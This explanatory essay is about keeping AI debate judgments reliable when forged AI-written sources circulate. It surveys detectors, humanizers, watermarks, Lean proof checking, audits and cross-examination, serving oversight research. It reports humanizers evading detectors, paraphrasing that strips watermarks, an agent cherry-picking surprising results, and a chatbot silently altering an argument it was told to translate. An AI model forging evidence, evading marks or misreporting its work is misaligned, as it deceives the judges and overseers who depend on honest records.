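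Court records are good evidence that somebody filed a document on a certain date, and sometimes that a witness swore to its contents. In 2023 lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and couldn't find them, which was strong evidence that they didn't exist, because legal databases cover such decisions almost completely. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew their own rulings after lawyers pointed out errors, which the judges later traced to their staff's use of AI. Argument between opposing sides worked in these cases roughly as the inventors of AI debate hoped it would, because the opponents had a reason to check for errors and a reliable collection to check against.

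Wikipedia requires its editors to cite published sources, and anyone can see who changed an article and when. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it has clear signs of unreviewed AI text, such as references that don't exist. This rule catches careless work, but it would not have caught the editor who spent about ten years writing more than 200 articles of invented Russian history for the Chinese edition, with references that few readers could check. A novelist exposed the hoax in 2022.

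### AI-text detectors

Another approach is to filter out AI-written text using detectors, which are accurate on text that nobody has tried to disguise. In tests for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models.

Detection results are much worse when people and AI have both worked on a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of academic papers. They had a model polish each abstract or write a new one from the paper, then ran the output through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to get past detectors.

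| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| The 2023–25 abstracts, polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts written by AI from the 2023–25 papers | 97% | 85% |
| All the AI versions from 2023–25, after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

Some of the recent originals were probably written with help from AI, so the flags in the second row aren't all mistakes. Flag rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. The rate of false alarms also depends on how people interpret a detector's output. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted its "mixed" label as AI use and accepted less confident results.

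Humanizers can introduce errors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested 11 commercial tools on texts containing numbers, names or quotations. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were only sample phrases. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. So disguising an accurate AI-written page may accidentally make it false.

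Wang and colleagues also found that detection of humanized AI text is improving. They asked a general-purpose model called Jev whether a person or an AI had written each text. Given one human text and one humanized text, Jev would rate the humanized one as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time, compared with 65% to 69% for four conventional detectors. But with a 50% cut-off, Jev also labelled 24% of the human texts as AI.

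Even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't show whether a document is true, because AI text isn't necessarily false. The content-farm articles in the study by Yu and colleagues were correct more often than the original pages. The reassuring result from Dolezal and colleagues on the web's accuracy is weaker support, because their fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, according to The Decoder.

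Filtering could even make matters worse. Suppose a search returns 100 honest trial reports that researchers have polished with AI and 10 forged ones run through a humanizer. At the rates Pangram achieved on the recent abstracts, removing every flagged report would leave about 20 honest ones and nearly all of the forgeries. The forged share would rise from 9% to about a third. This is an extreme case, because many honest researchers don't use AI to polish their reports, but the filter fails this way whenever forgers work harder to evade it than honest authors do.

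### Watermarks and the duty to mark AI text

A text watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into its model's choice of words. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether a passage follows the pattern more closely than expected by chance. The method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, needs a fairly long passage. It also has fewer word choices to use in factual writing, which is mostly what debaters quote, because often only one word is right.

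Watermarks survive light editing. In *ByteMark* (2026), researchers deleted 15% of the words at random or inserted random fragments, and could still separate SynthID text from human text almost perfectly. Rewording does much more damage. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) had a small model paraphrase watermarked text, which removed the mark in at least 98% of the cases where a detector had found one. Their detectors also missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing. They tested only 30 texts per method and used an open-source version of SynthID, so commercial systems may do better. But Tamim and Khan cite a larger study by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID text from 99.8% to 49.8%.

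A watermark shows that a particular company's model probably processed the text, but the model may have written all of it or only translated an honest researcher's report. The absence of a watermark shows very little, because a forger can reword the text or use a model that doesn't add one. Outsiders also can't easily check for watermarks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, most Claude models now add them, but only certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, can apply to use the detector.

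Developers are adding these marks largely because of the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission.

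The law leaves a lot of text unmarked:

- Tools that only help with standard editing, such as spelling correction, are exempt, and so is source code, according to GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*.
- Nobody has to go back and mark material generated before 2 August 2026.
- Very short texts are hard to mark without harming their quality. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

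Publishers of AI-generated text about matters of public interest have a separate duty to tell readers that AI produced it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The rules should make ordinary AI text easier to identify, particularly after February 2027, when signatories' detectors are due to start working together, according to PPC Land. They will do much less about people willing to invent a clinical trial, who could claim the exemption or ignore the law.

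### Do trusted-source lists exclude too much?

A developer might combine these checks into a list of sources that debaters may cite, such as government sites, established journals and major newspapers. Some evidence supports this, as Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the growth in AI text came from poorly connected sites.

Critics object that such a list favours established sources. A local reporter, a new journal or a patient with an unusual side effect may be the only source for something true, and a judge who sees only listed sources can't learn it. Listed sources make mistakes too, and if every listed newspaper repeats the same false press release, the judge can't find out. A list also shows forgers which sources to hack, buy or deceive.

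The best reply is to let the judge see unlisted sources too, and use the list to decide how much weight each source gets. In the caffeine example, a trial from a source with a 50% chance of supplying a forgery still had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so excluding it would lose evidence. But one forger could write five such trials, and they would take the judge to 88% if she treated them as independent. She should count them as roughly one source until something shows that they are separate.

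This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because obscure sources still start at a disadvantage and need a way to earn more weight without first becoming famous. Signatures help only sources whose names the judge already trusts, and getting into a journal takes months. A timestamp is much more accessible because it costs almost nothing and doesn't require the owner to give a name or reveal the document. A nurse who suspects that a hospital is hiding deaths can log a hash of her notes today. If the hospital disputes them in two years, she can show that she wrote them before the dispute began.

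## Checks that do not rest on a source's word

The nurse's timestamp shows when she wrote her notes. To find out whether the patients died, someone has to look elsewhere, such as in the public register of deaths. Publishing more text won't change the register, so checking it can serve as an anchor. The judge still has to trust something, and the table lists the checks that require the least trust first.

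| Check | What the judge still has to trust | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof-checking program and her reading of the statement | Whether a theorem follows from its definitions |
| Recalculation | The data | Whether the data give the reported result |
| New measurement | The people and instruments that make it | How things are now |
| Asking an institution | Its staff and records, and the channel she uses to reach it | Whether the institution did what a document claims |

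The order is different when the checks are ranked by time. A phone call takes minutes and a new measurement can take months, so a judge would usually call first.

### Formal proof

In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. In his post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, could not read the written version without AI help. Mathematicians could still be confident in the result because OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

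A Lean proof is computer code that starts from definitions and a statement of the theorem. Each step must follow by fixed rules from what came before, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. According to Lean's manual, a proof that the kernel accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in any files it imports.

This check does not depend on the author's honesty. The kernel would give the same result even if an outside AI had written the proof after reading a thousand forged pages. The proof's length also matters little. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable version, and it passed several independent checks, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports.

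The judge does have to confirm that the statement says what she asked. In Moshkovitz's summary, the Unique Games Conjecture concerns a list of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p),

where p is a large constant and "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture says that finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

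Small changes to this statement matter a great deal. If 99% became 100%, the problem would be easy, because one could pick a value for one unknown and use the equations to work out the connected ones. If 1% became 98%, the theorem would still be true but much weaker, and Lean would also accept a proof of it. Someone the judge trusts therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which is far less work than reading the proof.

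Lean's manual describes a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted authors, including misaligned AI. The judge's side writes the statement to be proved. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment, checks it again and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The manual adds that the result is meaningful only if the judge's statement is correct.

Lean also doesn't check the article that comes with a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to turn the argument into Lean code. The chatbot fixed the mistake instead of translating the argument faithfully, and Lean accepted the result.

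They found similar gaps in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the article bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In a debate, Bob could safely rely on the theorem. If he quoted the article's stronger bound, software would confirm that the quote matched the article, even though nobody had verified the bound itself.

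OpenAI released the Unique Games proof in a batch of 722 manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that undermined a central argument, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

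Even when Lean verifies a proof, it can't confirm how the proof was produced. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. No proof checker can settle that claim, or the claim that a caffeine trial took place, because both concern past events. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating claims like OpenAI's as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

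### Recalculation

When a claim rests on data, the judge can have someone rerun the calculation. This exposes arithmetic mistakes and results that the code never produced. It can also expose impossible figures. If 20 students each get a whole-number mark, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 71.32 is wrong.

Recalculation doesn't expose invented data. A forger can have a computer generate marks for 20 imaginary students and then average them correctly. Anyone who reruns the analysis will get the reported figures.

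Rerunning the code also won't show how an honest-looking result was chosen. If the research agent that Li and colleagues describe picked out its most surprising statistic, rerunning the code for that statistic gives the same number. The judge would need either a complete log of what the agent ran, kept by a system the agent can't edit, or new data to test the finding on.

### Measurement and contact

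The judge can't find out how long a passport takes through a proof or a recalculation, but she could have someone apply for one and count the days. A forger can't change that number by publishing more pages. However, the traveller who leaves in four weeks can't wait ten weeks for the answer.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that physics ultimately relies on experiments to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. Claims about caffeine can be tested the same way. A new trial can show whether caffeine helps students now, but not whether an earlier trial took place. If the new result disagrees with the earlier report, that report may be a forgery, or the students, doses or exams may have been different.

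Phoning the passport office is much quicker. The judge should get the number from somewhere unconnected with the disputed pages, such as a printed government directory or an old passport. A forged page could list the forger's own number, and an AI system can now answer the phone convincingly.

The reliability of the call then depends on where the person who answers gets the information. A clerk who reads the waiting time from the office's own system is a good source, but one who searches the web may read the forged page to the judge. Institutions can also have reasons to mislead, and a hospital that is hiding deaths would be a poor place to check the nurse's notes.

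### What a critic adds when the judge can check

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate helps when the judge has everything needed to check an answer. A stronger model wrote a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Consultancy had no critic, and the first model could choose the answer it thought best. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and the experimenters compared its verdict with test results or the puzzle's hidden answer.

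Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is especially useful in training. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant helped less than adding a critic.

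Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairings, these conditions are a plausible explanation but not yet a rule.

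Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening message, and later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. This suggests that oversight can take less effort, at least when the critic can point to something concrete, such as an input that makes the program fail. The experimenters leave open whether the result carries over to questions without such tests. If a caffeine trial is forged, for example, the judge can test the critic's objection only by going outside the debate.

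### Letting the opponent choose what to trace

Suppose Bob's case cites 200 sources, and it takes a person two hours to trace one back to something outside the web, such as the university where the trial supposedly took place. Tracing all 200 would take ten working weeks. Instead, the judge can let Alice name one source and have someone trace only that one.

In a game that Irving and colleagues built, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They argue in words, and each may reveal a single pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that this limit is less severe than it sounds. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect conceded the point. The option to reveal one pixel therefore restrains every claim about a pixel, even though the judge rarely sees a pixel.

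*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls the general method cross-examination. The simplest protocol for the passport plan was an example, since the judge checked only the step that Alice disputed. The number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. In the paper's model, the judge can look up the original input directly, which in the caffeine case would mean direct access to what happened in each trial.

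A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In other trials, two competing programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and to 74.4% when it didn't. The equivalent rule for citations would require Bob to state which sources his conclusion depends on before Alice chooses one to challenge. Otherwise he could reply that the source she exposed never mattered.

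### Random audits

Random checks can put an upper limit on the share of debaters' citations that are forged. Suppose a developer traces 60 citations, chosen at random from a very large pool that debaters have used, and finds no forgeries. If the true forgery rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%.

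This is useful because the likelihood-ratio calculations need an estimate of how common forgeries are, and auditing citations from real debates is one of the few ways to get one. But the developer learns little from it about a particular debate. If exactly one of Bob's 200 sources is a forgery, a random sample of 60 has only a 30% chance of including it. The developer would have to trace 190 to raise that to 95%, while an opponent who knows which source is forged has to trace only that one.

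Random checks can catch a false claim even when nobody suspects it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If there are J requirements and the organiser checks one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however clever the AI is. This guarantee does not hold when an opponent picks the check, because the opponent may pick a requirement that the schedule meets.

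Zhang and colleagues also point out that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose that tracing wrongly fails 2% of genuine sources, perhaps because a department has closed or nobody replies. If Bob must pass all 60 checks, an entirely honest case will fail about 70% of the time. A failed trace in a random audit should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone loses the debate because of it.

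### When the opponent chooses badly

If Alice doesn't know that any source is forged, her choice may be little better than a random one, which has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a single forgery. She may do worse than chance if she attacks sources that look weak and the forger has made its report look strong. A developer can limit this problem by letting Alice choose one source and drawing a few others at random.

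Alice can also misuse her choice by picking a genuine trial from a clinic that has since closed, knowing that nobody will be able to trace it. The judge should distinguish between a source shown to be false and one that nobody can confirm. If the university has complete records and the trial isn't in them, that is much stronger evidence of forgery than an unanswered phone call.

Exposing one source may not defeat an argument that draws on many. If Bob cites twenty forged trials and one is exposed, he still has nineteen. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that opponents can attack any overstated confidence. When a forgery is exposed, the judge should also check everything else that shares its origin.

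### Rules for the judge

**The judge should count independent origins rather than pages.** Forty pages about passports should count as one source until Bob shows that they rest on different data, or on researchers the judge can contact separately.

**Whoever relies on a source should show where it came from.** If Bob cites a trial, he has to name a person or record outside the web that can confirm it. Without this rule, Alice would have to prove that the trial never took place, which is usually impossible. If Bob can't name one, the judge should give the trial little weight but not ignore it, as with a source missing from a trusted list.

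Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by successfully arguing that the question can't be settled. The opponent can defeat this argument by producing evidence that settles it. If debaters couldn't win this way, one with only doubtful sources would do better to defend one of them than to admit that they are doubtful.

The size of the reward for pleading ignorance affects how often debaters do it. If the judge would accept the plea and it earned 0.6 of a win, a debater would gain by making it whenever its chance of successfully defending a definite answer was below 60%. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. A developer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance constantly, but would find it harder to notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and didn't, if its opponent failed to point this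 out.

### The caffeine review, check by check

Suppose Bob now defends a review that concludes caffeine improves exam results. The review pools nine trials of 40 students each. Six found effects averaging 0.05 standard deviations. The other three, which an outside AI invented, each reported 0.60. Neither the judge nor the debaters know that these three were invented, but Alice is suspicious of their large effects.

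A formal proof can confirm that the pooling method is valid if the trials are genuine and independent. Those conditions are assumptions of the theorem, so the proof provides no evidence that they hold.

Recalculation confirms Bob's figure of 0.23 as the average of the nine trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.44, so the review seems to have found a real benefit. The averages in the forged reports are all arithmetically possible, because the forger calculated them from marks generated for imaginary students.

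The judge then asks where the reports came from. Archived copies show that the three reports with large effects first appeared in the same week on one website. Until Bob shows that they describe separate trials, she counts them as one, and the confidence interval then includes zero.

Alice uses her challenge on one of the three. A researcher finds the university's number in an official directory and calls its ethics committee, which keeps a complete list of approved trials and has no record of this one. Bob can't name anyone else who approved or ran it. He has no better evidence for the other two, so the judge sets all three aside.

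| Stage | Trials counted | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After recalculation | 9 | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| After counting the linked reports as one | 7 | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.36 |
| After setting them aside | 6 | 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.30 |

The remaining trials are consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect, or some harm. Alice should win if she argues that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and lose if she claims it proves that caffeine is useless.

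Even then, much remains unverified. Nobody has traced the other six trials. If a random audit picked two of them and both ethics committees confirmed their approval, the judge would know that someone had planned those trials, but not that the researchers reported the marks honestly. The exam offices could check the marks, though privacy rules may stop them from sharing any. The judge also wouldn't know how many trials found no benefit and went unpublished.

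Only a new trial could settle the main question without relying on any of these reports. It would need nearly 800 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the plan's criteria require at least six weeks of caffeine before a final exam. The result would have a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations. The judge would still have to trust whoever ran the trial, and the result might not hold for other students, doses or exams.

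### Cost and competition

Challenge-driven tracing takes little work for one debate but a lot for training. If a developer ran 10,000 debates a day and traced one source in each, at two hours a source, it would need 2,500 people working full time. Tracing one source in just 1% of the debates would take 25 people.

Irving and colleagues suggest saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it for most debates. For tracing, such a model could learn from the 1% that people had checked. However, its input would be only the text, so it might learn what traceable sources usually look like, and a forger could imitate that. It would be better to save time by keeping a record of every trace, because a source traced once doesn't need tracing again unless new doubts arise.

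A developer that runs all these checks will be slower than one that doesn't. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones, and recent events in mathematics show how strong the pressure to move quickly can be. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing to run its frontier model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then released hundreds of manuscripts when fewer than half of the main results had a Lean version. Checking mathematics takes less trust than checking work in any other field and no contact with the outside world, so developers may be even more tempted to skip checks in other fields that take weeks.

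Withholding results has drawbacks too. OpenAI has kept from the public a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians complain that this kind of secrecy makes needless errors more likely, since outsiders can't look for mistakes in work they can't see.

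A technical lead gives a developer more time to check evidence. A developer that is six months ahead could wait for the result of a caffeine trial and still release its system first. Its more capable debaters might also detect inconsistencies that weaker ones would miss. But the three invented trials would still be on the web, where its system would find them as easily as any other developer's, and better models can't shorten a six-week trial.
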